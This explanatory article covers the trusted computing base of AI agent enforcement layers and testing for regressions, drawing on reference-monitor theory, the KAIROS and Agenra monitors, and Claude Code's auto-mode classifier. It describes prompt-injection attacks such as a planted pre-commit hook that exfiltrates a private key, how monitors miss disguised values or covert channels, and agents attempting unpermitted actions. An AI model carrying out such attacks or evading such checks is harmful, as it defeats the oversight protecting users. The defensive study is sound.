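# The Trusted Computing Base of AI Agent Enforcement Layers and How to Test It for Regressions

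## The trusted computing base of an AI agent, and what a regression in it is

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act through tools, for example to read files, run commands or send messages on someone's behalf. The model makes mistakes, and it can treat text in the material it reads as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection. Organizations that run agents therefore set rules for what an agent may do and enforce them with software around the model. The trusted computing base (TCB) of an agent is every component whose failure could let the agent break those rules. Engineers working for the US military developed the concept in the 1970s for computers that many people shared, and several 2026 papers apply it to agents.

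The software in that base changes between releases, and a change can remove a protection that users still rely on. Such a loss is a TCB regression. To test for one, a developer has to know which components are in the base and what each must guarantee.

### One tool call, from proposal to effect

Suppose a company has an assistant that handles incoming invoices. It has one tool to read files, one to write files and one to send mail. Its policy is the set of rules that fix which effects the company allows. The assistant may read and write files only under /work/invoices. It may send mail only to company addresses, and mail with an attachment needs a human's approval. An employee asks it to send last month's invoice from a supplier to the accounts department.

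The model never contacts the mail server directly. It works through the harness, the program that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its session. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, defines the harness as the runtime infrastructure that "mediates between model output and external action". For this request, the harness sends the model the standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the employee's message and the session so far. The model returns text that includes a tool call, a structured request to run a function. This call contains the name of the mail tool, a recipient, a subject, a body and the path of a file to attach. At this point the tool call is only a proposal and has had no effect outside the agent.

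Before running the call, the harness passes it to an enforcement point, which holds an action until software has checked it against the policy. One file can have several names, so a path resolver works out which file the path refers to. The enforcement layer (all the code and configuration that applies the policy) compares the result with /work/invoices, then looks up the recipient in the company's address directory. Because the call includes an attachment, the layer also looks for a record that a person approved the call. If any check fails, the enforcement layer refuses the call and the model receives the refusal as its result. If all the checks succeed, the mail connector, a program that exchanges data with the mail server, logs in with a stored credential and sends the message. The call has an effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the agent, only when the message is sent.

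*AGATE* (2026), a design for a defence inside the harness, divides the same route into the model's context, the middleware that dispatches calls, and the host's assets, such as files, credentials and external destinations. It measures security by changes to those assets. By that measure, a model that writes an alarming sentence or proposes sending mail to a stranger has not yet breached security.

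### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, gives the oldest account of what an enforcement point needs. The Air Force wanted one computer to serve users with different security clearances, some of whom could write their own programs for it. The study found that the operating systems of the day could not keep such users apart. The systems' central programs had unrestricted access to memory, so every part of them had to be correct, but they ran to some 100,000 instructions or more, too many for anyone to confirm this in practice.

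Anderson's remedy, which he credited to earlier work by Lampson, Graham, Denning and others, was to gather the security checks into one small mechanism. A reference monitor compares every reference that a running program makes to data, other programs or devices with the references its user may make, including the kind of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson called the hardware and software that put this concept into practice the reference validation mechanism, and set it three requirements:

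- It must be tamper proof. If anyone can alter it "either programatically or manually", its integrity has no guarantee.
- It must always be invoked, for all programs, the operating system included. Security engineers now call this property complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to assure that it is correct. Elsewhere in the report Anderson asks for a mechanism small enough to test "exhaustively if necessary", and he equates the requirement with being capable of proof.

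For the invoice assistant, these requirements mean that the agent must be unable to rewrite the checks, every file operation and message must pass through them, and the checks must be simple enough for someone to work out what they do in every case. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for agents, adopts all three requirements and leaves the agent and its model outside the trusted computing base.

The name "trusted computing base" spread in the years after Anderson's report. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used it for all the access control mechanisms in an operating system, which she treated as an implementation of Anderson's monitor. She added that complete mediation requires the base to control access to its own code and private data, a requirement that matters a good deal for agents. The US Department of Defense (1985) set the standard definition in its *Trusted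 Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. It defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The current entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has nearly the same wording.

The base can be much larger than the monitor Anderson hoped for. The Department of Defense chose the term partly to cover systems too big or complex to meet his third requirement, where the base might be the entire system. It warned that confidence falls as the base contains more code.

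A "trusted" component is one the system depends on, whether or not it deserves that trust. An address directory that nobody has audited for five years is as much a trusted component of the invoice assistant as a path resolver backed by a mathematical proof, because mail goes to the wrong people if either returns a wrong result about what the policy permits. The TCB is therefore the set of components where a fault is dangerous, and a developer should want it to be small.

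### Which parts of the invoice assistant belong

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes a small amount of software and hardware on which security depends from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. This distinction gives a usable test for membership in the TCB. A component is in the TCB if its misbehaviour could lead to a violation of the policy even when every other part of the enforcement layer works as designed. The test makes no assumption about what the model outputs or what the documents it reads contain.

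Lampson and colleagues allow a component outside the base to "misbehave" in ways that make the system deny access it should have granted, but never in ways that make it grant access it should have denied. For example, if the invoice assistant's model crashes, no invoices go out, but the policy still holds.

| Component | Verdict | What its misbehaviour alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Out | Propose forbidden calls, which the enforcement layer refuses |
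| Prompt | Out | Make the model propose different calls |
| Path resolver | In | Report a payroll file as lying under /work/invoices |
| Policy file | In | Permit another folder, or drop the approval rule |
| Mail connector | In | Send to a recipient other than the one in the checked call |
| Address directory | In | List an outsider's address as a company address |
| Approval record | In | Release an attachment that nobody approved |
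| Credentials | In | Let whoever obtains them send mail without any check |
| Updater | In | Replace any of the enforcement components with a faulty one |

Whether the model belongs in the TCB is open to dispute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt, along with the tool-execution machinery and the storage and issuing of secrets. But it also calls the language model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before execution. These two statements are consistent only if security includes more than the enforced policy. A corrupted model can harm the company by sending the right invoice to the wrong colleague or writing nonsense into a permitted file. Neither action breaks the invoice assistant's three rules, so the model is outside the TCB for those rules.

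If the company relies only on the model to follow a rule in its prompt, however, the model and its prompt are both in the TCB. For example, the only thing that stops mail to outsiders might be a sentence in the prompt asking the model not to send any. The model and prompt are poorly suited to enforcing rules because injected text can change the model's behavior and nobody can test the model on every input.

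Keeping the model out of the trusted computing base also has a drawback, because the policy must then state everything that matters. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares an agent driven by a language model with a reference agent that carries out a fixed plan, both under the same monitor. In its payment example, the reference agent pays at most once, while the model-driven agent pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill. A rule that judges each payment separately may not address this kind of harm, but the paper's catalogue of policies includes one that does, a limit on the number of payment calls.

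The path resolver and the mail connector are both in the base because the call that the enforcement layer checks has to be the call that takes effect. The resolver must identify the same file that the file tool will open a moment later, and the connector must send only to the checked recipient. Whether a component is in the base depends on the rule in question and on what other protections exist. Suppose the company's mail server independently rejects any message from the assistant to an outside address. Then neither a faulty connector nor a faulty server can break the recipient rule by itself, and the test, read too literally, would exclude both. Mail could still get out if both failed, so a careful inventory lists the pair as one component. The connector also remains in the base for the attachment rule, because the mail server has no information about approvals.

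Two entries in the table are plain data. The Department of Defense's definition allows for this by making correct enforcement depend on both the mechanisms and the parameters that administrators enter. A perfect checker with a wrong policy file enforces the wrong policy. The address directory is in the base if the enforcement layer relies on it to decide what counts as a company address. *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges this dependence, noting that a compromised directory can return a wrong address to a monitor that follows its rule correctly. If the enforcement layer instead compares each address with its own fixed list, and the model uses the directory only to find a colleague, the base includes the list but not the directory.

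Approval needs more care because it involves a person. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, counts the human operator as part of the TCB at the moment of accepting an approval. *AGATE* includes the stored approval state and the authentic delivery of the approval event, but a model's claim that someone has approved an action has no effect. The person and the TCB need a channel that untrusted software cannot imitate, which the Orange Book calls a trusted path. The scope of an approval also matters. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* distinguishes an approval that allows the next call on a tool from one that allows a single exact call. With the looser kind, an employee who approves the supplier's invoice may release whatever attachment the model proposes next. The invoice assistant's rule makes sense only with the stricter kind, where the record fixes the recipient, the text and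 the contents of the attachment.

Cryptography can shrink this part of the base. Lampson and colleagues point out that a digitally signed message can be kept in untrusted storage, because a simple check shows whether the signer sent it. Likewise, if the signature on an approval covers the exact call, the database that stores the approval no longer belongs to the TCB, though the signing key and the checking code still do. But the signature does not show whether the agent has already used the approval, so the enforcement layer still needs a protected record of used approvals.

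The trusted computing base includes the credentials because an agent that can read the mail password and reach the mail server can bypass the enforcement point, which breaks complete mediation. It includes the updater because the updater can rewrite the rest of the base. The Department of Defense required continuous protection of the trusted mechanisms against tampering and unauthorized change, and said this requirement had implications for the system's whole life cycle. Signed releases remove the download server from the base by the same reasoning as signed approvals, but a valid signature is not evidence that the new release still enforces the policy.

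By the same test, the base also includes components beneath all nine, among them the host operating system, the language interpreter and the storage backend, which *Agent libOS* lists in its own base. Location matters too, because the assistant may write anywhere under /work/invoices. It could therefore change a policy file or an unsigned approval record in that folder with an ordinary, permitted tool call. This is the simplest argument for isolating the enforcement layer from the agent.

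### When a change becomes a regression

A TCB regression is a change after which a security property that the enforcement layer used to provide no longer holds. The term is not standard, and the Orange Book's glossary has no entry for it. More precisely, let *D* be a deployment, consisting of the enforcement code, the effective configuration (the settings in force after defaults, files and overrides combine), the tool definitions, and the placement of each component. Let *P* be a property over every call that the model might propose, such as "no mail leaves for an address outside the company". A change from *D* to *D′* is a TCB regression with respect to *P* when *P* holds for *D* and fails for *D′*.

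The definition compares two deployments, so evidence for a regression has to come from both, such as a test in which a forbidden call is refused before the change and allowed after it. A useful list of properties has many specific entries, because a broad property that is already false can't reveal a further loss of protection. Suppose an old release of the invoice assistant checked ordinary paths correctly but followed links that led out of the permitted folder. The broad property "no file outside /work/invoices is opened" was already false, so it would stay false if a later release also broke the check on ordinary paths. Only a narrower property about ordinary paths would change from true to false.

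The faulty link handling in that example has been present since the first release. It needs repair as urgently as a regression does, and a test should then check that it does not return. Unlike a regression, it can't be found by comparing the new release with the old one, because both accept the same forbidden call. A tester has to compare behaviour with the policy itself.

Replacing the model can cause a TCB regression only where the model is part of the TCB, as with the rule that existed only in the prompt. Suppose the company installs a new model that follows injected instructions twice as often. The enforcement layer will refuse more calls, but every property still holds, so there is no TCB regression. The assistant may still have become less useful and more likely to do harm through calls that the policy allows. The new model may also expose a hole in the enforcement layer by proposing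 a kind of call that the old model never did. That is not a regression either, because the hole existed before the model changed.

Code changes are the obvious source of regressions. A developer cleaning up the file tool might move the folder check ahead of the path resolver, so that the enforcement layer checks the path as the model wrote it instead of the file it resolves to. Invoices would still open normally, and a test suite that tries only legitimate work would still pass.

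Configuration can do the same damage without any change to the code. For example, a release might rename the setting that requires approval for attachments and turn it off by default. If the company's policy file still uses the old name, the effective configuration no longer requires approval, even though the file has not changed. Nibaldi recommended keeping policy separate from mechanism so that a policy change would not require rewriting or re-verifying the base. That separation is still good design, but it means that a proof or test of the mechanism does not cover the settings a company uses.

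A change to a tool definition is easier to overlook, since developers tend to see it as a new feature. If the mail tool gains a CC field and the enforcement layer still checks only the recipient field, mail can reach an outsider through a call that passes every check. A new tool that nobody has classified raises the same problem. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, therefore includes in its TCB the tools' identifiers and their classification as sensitive tools or data tools. An enforcement layer that refuses unknown tools and unknown fields fails closed, so the new feature stays unusable until someone writes a rule for it.

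Moving the checks can cause a regression even if the code, settings and tool definitions stay the same. A company might move the checks and their policy file from a protected service into the folder and process that the agent uses, perhaps to avoid a network connection. At first, every call gets the same answer as before. But Anderson's first requirement no longer holds, because the agent can now alter the file that limits it. A test that only submits forbidden calls will miss this regression. To catch it, the test also has to try to change the policy from the agent's side.

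## KAIROS: a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine

A developer can keep the checks out of the agent's reach by running them on a separate machine. KAIROS, the research system described in *Kairos* (October 2026), does this by running the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The microVM contains the harness, the tools, the agent's memory and every program the agent starts. The monitor runs on the host, the computer that runs the microVM, and checks whatever crosses the boundary between the two.

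At the edge of the virtual machine, KAIROS can observe actions that do not appear as tool calls. The invoice assistant's enforcement point received a tool call with a named recipient and attachment. A coding agent can also write and run a script that changes files or contacts servers without any further tool call, so a monitor that checks only tool calls misses those actions. KAIROS receives the same kind of file operation whether a tool or a script writes the file. It also needs no changes to the agent, so it works with closed-source products and does not have to be refitted after each update.

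### Confinement and authorization

*Kairos* distinguishes confinement from authorization. Confinement is the guarantee that effects leave the agent's environment only through the monitor, and only after the monitor releases them. Authorization is the decision about which effects to release.

An agent can be perfectly confined and still do harm. Suppose the invoice assistant runs in a sealed virtual machine whose only exit is a monitored mail connection. If the monitor releases every message, the assistant can still mail the payroll to a stranger. Even flawless mail rules can't prevent this if the machine has a second, unmonitored connection. KAIROS claims confinement even against an entirely hostile agent, but its authorization depends on a policy, on assumptions about the agent and sometimes on a language model's judgement. KAIROS therefore measures authorization and does not guarantee it.

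### One write and one request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to set up a project. The agent reads a web guide with instructions to install a pre-commit hook, a script that the version control system Git runs before each commit. Many projects use such hooks for good reasons, and a malicious hook may look the same as a legitimate one until it runs.

The project folder stays on the host. An overlay file system combines the original folder, as a read-only layer, with an upper layer that collects every change. A program on the host serves the combined view to the virtual machine and carries out the file operations. When the agent writes the hook, the new file goes into the upper layer. The agent can read and run the hook, but the developer's folder is unchanged.

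The monitor then gives one of three verdicts. It refuses an effect that the policy explicitly forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a destination or a command, come from a trusted source and the data it carries is cleared for its destination. It defers everything else. The operator's policy file lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. The hook comes from a web page that the policy does not list as trusted, so the monitor defers the write.

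The agent keeps working while the monitor holds the hook and its effects. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send the developer's private key to an outside server. The policy forbids that request, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor then passes the deferred write to what *Kairos* calls a decision oracle, which can be a person, another policy engine or, by default, a separate language model without tools. The oracle receives the user's task, the policy, the record of events and the untrusted text that led to the write. In this case, the oracle rejects the hook, so the monitor discards the change and notifies the agent. If the oracle had approved the hook, the monitor would have merged it into the project folder.

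A firewall rule redirects all outbound network traffic to a proxy on the host. The proxy decrypts each request so that the monitor can check it, then makes its own encrypted connection to the server. Suppose the agent tries to post a comment on an issue tracker. This policy treats the user's task as trusted, so if the task gives the tracker's address and the comment contains only public data, the proxy sends the request. If the agent found the address in an email, the monitor defers the request, and the proxy holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that the agent can continue. A request to fetch a web page can't be deferred, because the agent needs the page itself, so the oracle has to decide on it before the proxy sends it.

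The prototype can keep only one group of deferred effects open at a time. If another effect needs to be held, or the agent makes a request that changes something on a server, the oracle must first settle the open group. Evidence that a write was bad may therefore arrive after the oracle has decided.

The monitor cannot follow a value through the language model, so it compares text to decide where the value came from. A steering value counts as trusted if it matches a value from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. To detect secrets, the monitor searches each outgoing effect for pieces of the sensitive text the agent has read. If it fails to recognize a trusted address, it defers a harmless request, but if it fails to recognize a secret, the secret may leak. KAIROS's authorization, unlike its confinement, therefore assumes that the agent may follow injected instructions but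 does not deliberately disguise the values it handles.

### What confinement rests on

*Kairos* states three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

In the argument for them, σ is the sequence of events at the boundary and obs(σ) is the sequence that outsiders can observe. An effect enters obs(σ) only when the monitor releases it, so a refused effect never appears there. Ensuring that σ contains every event is harder, and KAIROS relies on assumptions to do so.

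KAIROS assumes that the only ways out are the file channel, the network channel and the terminal through which the user talks to the agent. It must also assume that the model provider does not cooperate with the attacker, because the proxy logs traffic to the provider but never blocks it. An operator could drop this assumption by running the model inside the virtual machine. KAIROS also assumes that the host and the monitor are correct. Its threat model excludes escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels (such as signals hidden in the timing of permitted actions), attacks on availability and harm done by the text of the agent's reply.

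The assumption about the channels can become false without any change to the monitor's code. A rebuilt network setup might omit the firewall rule, or an operator might share a second host folder directly with the virtual machine because the overlay is slow. Either change would be a TCB regression, even though the monitor would still decide correctly on every event that reached it. One test is to stop the proxy and check that the virtual machine cannot reach a test server.

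KAIROS leaves the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine, which makes the firewall rule even more important. The agent cannot use a password alone to bypass the monitor, because every connection still goes through the proxy.

#### Is this base small enough to verify?

KAIROS's trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. *Kairos* assumes that this base is small enough to validate but does not report its code size.

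That assumption is hard to accept because the base includes a Linux host, the hypervisor, the overlay file system, the program that serves files, the proxy, and KAIROS's own code for tracking values and reaching verdicts. A modern Linux kernel alone is far larger than the 100,000 instructions that Anderson's study considered too many to check. The proxy also has to handle requests from a possibly hostile agent and replies from servers that an attacker may control.

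Like KAIROS, a tool-call monitor depends on the host operating system, so KAIROS mainly adds the hypervisor, the file server and the proxy. In return, it covers scripts as well as tool calls, and the agent does not share a kernel with the host. That seems a good tradeoff for a coding agent, but KAIROS still does not meet Anderson's third requirement. A developer could realistically aim to exhaustively test the code that chooses among the three verdicts, or prove it correct, but could not do so for the whole trusted computing base.

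The size of the base also affects maintenance. The kernel, hypervisor and proxy have their own developers and release schedules. An update to any of them changes KAIROS's base, so the confinement tests should run again even if KAIROS itself hasn't changed.

### What a monitor gains by holding an effect

Deferral has a theoretical basis in research on what monitors can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would violate the policy. These monitors have no information about the program's future steps or about what it might have done in another run.

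Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which rule out some "bad thing" during a run. More exactly, if a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that run has no continuation that satisfies the property. His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file, and it stops the program at the first attempt to send a message after a read.

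Many reasonable policies are not safety properties. A promise that a customer will eventually receive a service they paid for is not one, because any unfinished run could still deliver it. A ban on information flow cannot even be checked one run at a time, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on whether the output would have differed if the secret had been different. A monitor can approximate such a policy by enforcing a stricter one, but it will then forbid some legitimate runs, or in the extreme case all runs.

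The monitor must also be able to stop the events that matter. Schneider points out that no monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds by stopping a program, because the clock keeps running. Basin et al. (2012) refine his theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Schneider warns that the rule against sending after reading works only if the monitor recognizes every way to send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. This applies directly to agents. KAIROS reduces the problem by treating everything that leaves over the network channel as a possible disclosure, whichever program sent it.

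The pre-commit hook shows why a monitor needs to do more than allow or stop actions. When the agent writes the hook, the run may still turn out to be harmless, so a monitor with only those two options must either reject useful hooks or accept malicious ones. It could stop the later attempt to send the private key, but by then the hook would already be in the project folder.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors with more options. An edit automaton is a mathematical model of a monitor that can suppress a program's action without stopping the program, and can insert actions itself. KAIROS does both when it holds a write, suppressing it at first and inserting it later if the oracle releases it.

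Ligatti and colleagues require a useful monitor to be sound, meaning that all observable actions obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that the monitor does not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it. KAIROS may release effects later and in a different order than the agent produced them, so its transparency depends on whether the delay or the new order affects anyone outside. For example, it is safe to delay a write to a file that nobody else reads until the task ends, but it may not be safe to delay a message in a live negotiation.

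The gain disappears when the agent has to wait for the result of each action. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a program may perform its actions in any order, a monitor that must release each acceptable action before it looks at the next can enforce only safety properties. This holds even if the monitor can suppress and insert actions. KAIROS faces the same limit when the agent fetches a web page, because it must decide before later evidence arrives. Holding therefore helps with file writes and with requests whose real reply the agent does not need at once.

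### The evaluation

The main test of KAIROS is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office tasks and 629 attack cases, in which text planted in the agent's material is meant to redirect it. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases. AutoDojo has 389 cases with an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites the planted text over six rounds to get past the defence. In the table, attack success is the share of attack cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, and benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

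| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, KAIROS | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 1.3% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| AgentDojo | Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 2.4% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

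GPT-4.1 was the decision oracle in all these tests. The undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the papers that introduced those benchmarks.

A strict configuration never consults the oracle and refuses everything that the policy cannot approve by itself. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it completed only 42.7% of the benign tasks, while attack success was about the same as with the oracle. Schneider's theory predicts this loss of legitimate work when a monitor enforces a stricter policy than the intended one. Nearly all the measured security came from the fixed policy, and deferring to the oracle recovered the legitimate work that the policy alone would have blocked.

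Other defences made different trade-offs on the same test. CaMeL, which turns the user's task into a program and runs it under information-flow rules, allowed only 0.2% of attacks but completed 38.0% of benign tasks. Progent, which uses a language model to derive limits on tool calls from the task, completed 78.2% of benign tasks and allowed 11.5% of attacks. Against the adaptive attacker, 7.7% of attacks on Progent succeeded, a slightly lower rate than for KAIROS.

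With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, the policy directly released 83% of effects in benign runs and 72% under attack, which limited the oracle's role. The oracle refused only one effect in the benign runs.

Utility fell more on long tasks. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% without a defence to 37.1% with KAIROS, because later steps often needed an effect that the monitor was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. A release covers only one effect, so the monitor defers the same untrusted value again the next time it appears.

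The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, which the oracle then treats as the user's own. AutoDojo's attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. An attacker who knew KAIROS's design and its oracle might succeed more often, so 8.8% is not an upper limit.

These results provide little evidence about confinement, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and have no virtual machine to escape from. The developers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. It also gave the monitor information that would be missing at a real boundary, such as the tool's name and which argument held the destination. At the edge of a virtual machine, the monitor would receive file operations and web requests, and it might have to defer more of them. The result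 for real coding tasks remains unknown.

The developers ran each configuration once, and with 97 tasks, the difference between 85.1% and 82.7% is no evidence that KAIROS makes an agent more useful. The tested version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may follow fewer of these injections. A more capable agent might also be better at disguising values, and KAIROS's matching cannot handle disguised values.

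The developers did measure the overhead of the actual isolation layer. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each operation on a small file and 1.15 milliseconds to each allowed request, which is little compared with a model's response time. On AgentDojo, calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% in benign runs and 33.6% under attack.

### Whether a model's verdict can belong to the base

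*Kairos* places the oracle outside the trusted computing base for confinement, so no answer from the oracle can make an effect bypass the monitor. The oracle can release only what the policy has deferred, and it can't override a refusal. If its answer is unreadable or the call to the model fails, the monitor refuses the effect.

Authorization, by contrast, can depend on the oracle. Suppose the property is "no request goes to an address that an attacker supplied". If the oracle wrongly releases such a request, the property fails even though every other part works as designed, so the oracle is in the base for that property by the membership test used for the invoice assistant. It is outside the base for any property that a refusal rule enforces, such as a ban on deleting a project's history. The benchmark policies contained no refusal rules because the developers did not want to block the attacks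 by writing rules for them in advance. An operator who wants firm limits on the oracle has to write refusal rules.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) keeps models out of the base more broadly. It proposes a layer of system software that manages agents as an operating system manages programs. The base contains the policy engine, the code that checks permissions and carries out actions, the sandbox controls and the audit log. It excludes language models, summarizers and heuristic classifiers. The first architectural rule is that no action with an outside effect may run without a deterministic decision to allow it, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision.

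Sharma and Shah also allow an exception that weakens the exclusion. When a policy depends on a judgement that fixed rules cannot make well, such as whether a document contains confidential information, they let a classifier outside the base supply the judgement and deterministic code apply the result. But if the rule is "send the document only if the classifier labels it public", a confidential document mislabelled as public can be sent. The classifier then has the same role as the invoice assistant's address directory, so it belongs in the base for that rule.

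The split is still useful for testing. Sharma and Shah recommend recording the classifier's outputs together with everything else that affected a decision. A developer can then replay the recorded labels and check that the deterministic code makes the same decisions. Checking whether the labels were right requires a separate test. Sharma and Shah present an architecture and criteria for evaluating it, but no measurements of a working system.

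Even a deterministic model would not provide the assurance of correctness that Anderson required. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text could still be wrong about a text that nobody had tested, and an attacker could find wording that produces a wrong answer.

Commercial products have nevertheless given models this role. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model classifier approves or blocks many actions that a user would otherwise review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow read-only tools and file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the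 agent cannot argue for a bad action, and the results because they may contain injected text. KAIROS's oracle, by contrast, receives the untrusted text as evidence, which gives it more information but also gives an attacker a way to influence it.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the company's agents had attempted in real sessions without proper permission, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but had taken something the user said earlier as consent. The classifier is part of the trusted computing base for any rule that it alone enforces.

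The human reviewer the classifier replaces was also part of the trusted computing base, and may be worse at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The gap is still large, and approval by a tired person is weak protection. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

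The same announcement reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test offers little evidence about what the classifier adds.

Claude Code also has fixed rules. Most of a user's permission rules apply before the classifier, although auto mode sets aside those that would allow almost any command. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. A hard deny is weaker than a refusal rule in KAIROS because the classifier still has to recognize that an action belongs to the category, whereas the KAIROS monitor applies the refusal rule before the oracle is involved.

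A classifier also complicates the idea of a regression, because an update can reduce misses overall and still let through attacks that were blocked before. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The overall rate hides the new misses, so a developer who updates a classifier needs to compare the two versions case by case. Any action that must never get through needs a fixed rule that does not depend on the classifier's answer.

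## Agenra: a tool-call monitor with a machine-checked core

A fixed rule protects a user only if the code that applies it is correct, and KAIROS's trusted computing base is too big for anyone to prove correct. Agenra, a research monitor for tool calls, aims to prove only the part that makes the decisions. Its developers wrote that part in Lean, a programming language in which they can also state theorems about a program and have a computer check the proofs. The rest is Python code, which reads the policy, receives the agent's proposals, runs the tools and returns the results.

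### One rule and the state behind it

The main example in *Agenra* is an assistant that must send Alice one email containing the public part of a private report. Its tools can read the report, reduce it to approved fields (the Sanitize tool), look up Alice's directory record, extract her address and send mail. A document may contain instructions to send the raw report, use another address or send the email again.

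The policy line `message.send(@target)` permits the mail. `@target` is a slot, a placeholder that is empty when the task starts. Another line allows it to be filled only with the destination field of a successful result from the lookup tool. The permission has a quota of one send. The application installs these rules before the agent starts, and nothing a tool returns can change them.

Suppose the agent has looked up Alice, and the Lean core has stored alice@example.org in the slot. The agent now proposes to send the shortened report to that address. It refers to both values by handles, which are names for stored results, so it can't submit the raw report while claiming to submit the shortened one. The core then reads four things from its state:

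- The sensitivity labels of the values in the call. The core takes the highest, so a message that mixes the shortened report with the original counts as confidential.
- The tool that produced the message body.
- The address in the slot.
- The number of sends left on two lists, the user's permissions and a separate ceiling for the application.

The core allows the call if the combined label is public, Sanitize produced the body, the recipient matches the slot, and both lists have a send left. It deducts the send from both lists before the mail tool runs. If the tool then reports a failure, the core does not restore the quota, since the message may have gone out anyway.

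Whether the core allows a call therefore depends on what happened earlier. It refuses this one before the lookup, allows it once afterwards, and refuses any repeat. If a second lookup returns a different address, the core disables the slot for the rest of the task. The application can also require a person's approval, which covers one exact call. A recomputed summary needs a new approval even if its text is identical.

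### What Lean proves

A theorem about the core covers every sequence of calls that meets its assumptions, including sequences that nobody has tested. The main results are:

- If the core admits a call with an origin rule, the argument really comes from the required tool. In the example, no mail leaves with a body that Sanitize did not produce.
- Both permission lists cover every declared effect of an admitted call, and no permission exceeds its quota. An address in a slot always comes from a successful run of the designated lookup, and a disabled slot stays disabled.
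- The core uses up a matching approval before a protected tool runs, and no approval releases two calls.
- No admitted external message contains data that descends from a confidential source, unless the data passed through a trusted release step such as Sanitize.

Lean checks these results to different depths. It fully checks the origin result for the functions that actually run. For quotas, slots and approvals, it checks selected operations of the running core, and the argument about a whole task also relies on steps worked out on paper. The result about confidential data holds for the running core if tools leave sensitivity unchanged, except in the trusted release steps, and if the application declares every input that a tool uses.

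All these results assume that the core handles one call at a time. A lock in the runtime enforces this.

### When a wider permission breaks a task

*Agenra* is mostly about the effect of editing a policy, which matters for regression testing. Suppose a task may delete files A and B once each. Its permission list has one permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file, which looks like a harmless addition.

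The core counts each call against the first matching permission that has quota left. If the agent deletes A first, that deletion now uses up the widened permission, and the later deletion of B fails. The agent can also delete A twice, once under each permission. The edit therefore blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. A test of single requests would still pass, because the new policy allows either deletion on its own. A test that deletes B and then A would also pass.

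Let *P* be the user's list, *A* the application's list, and Adm(*P*, *A*) the set of call sequences, with their results, that the monitor admits. An edit preserves existing work if

Adm(*P*, *A*) ⊆ Adm(*P′*, *A′*).

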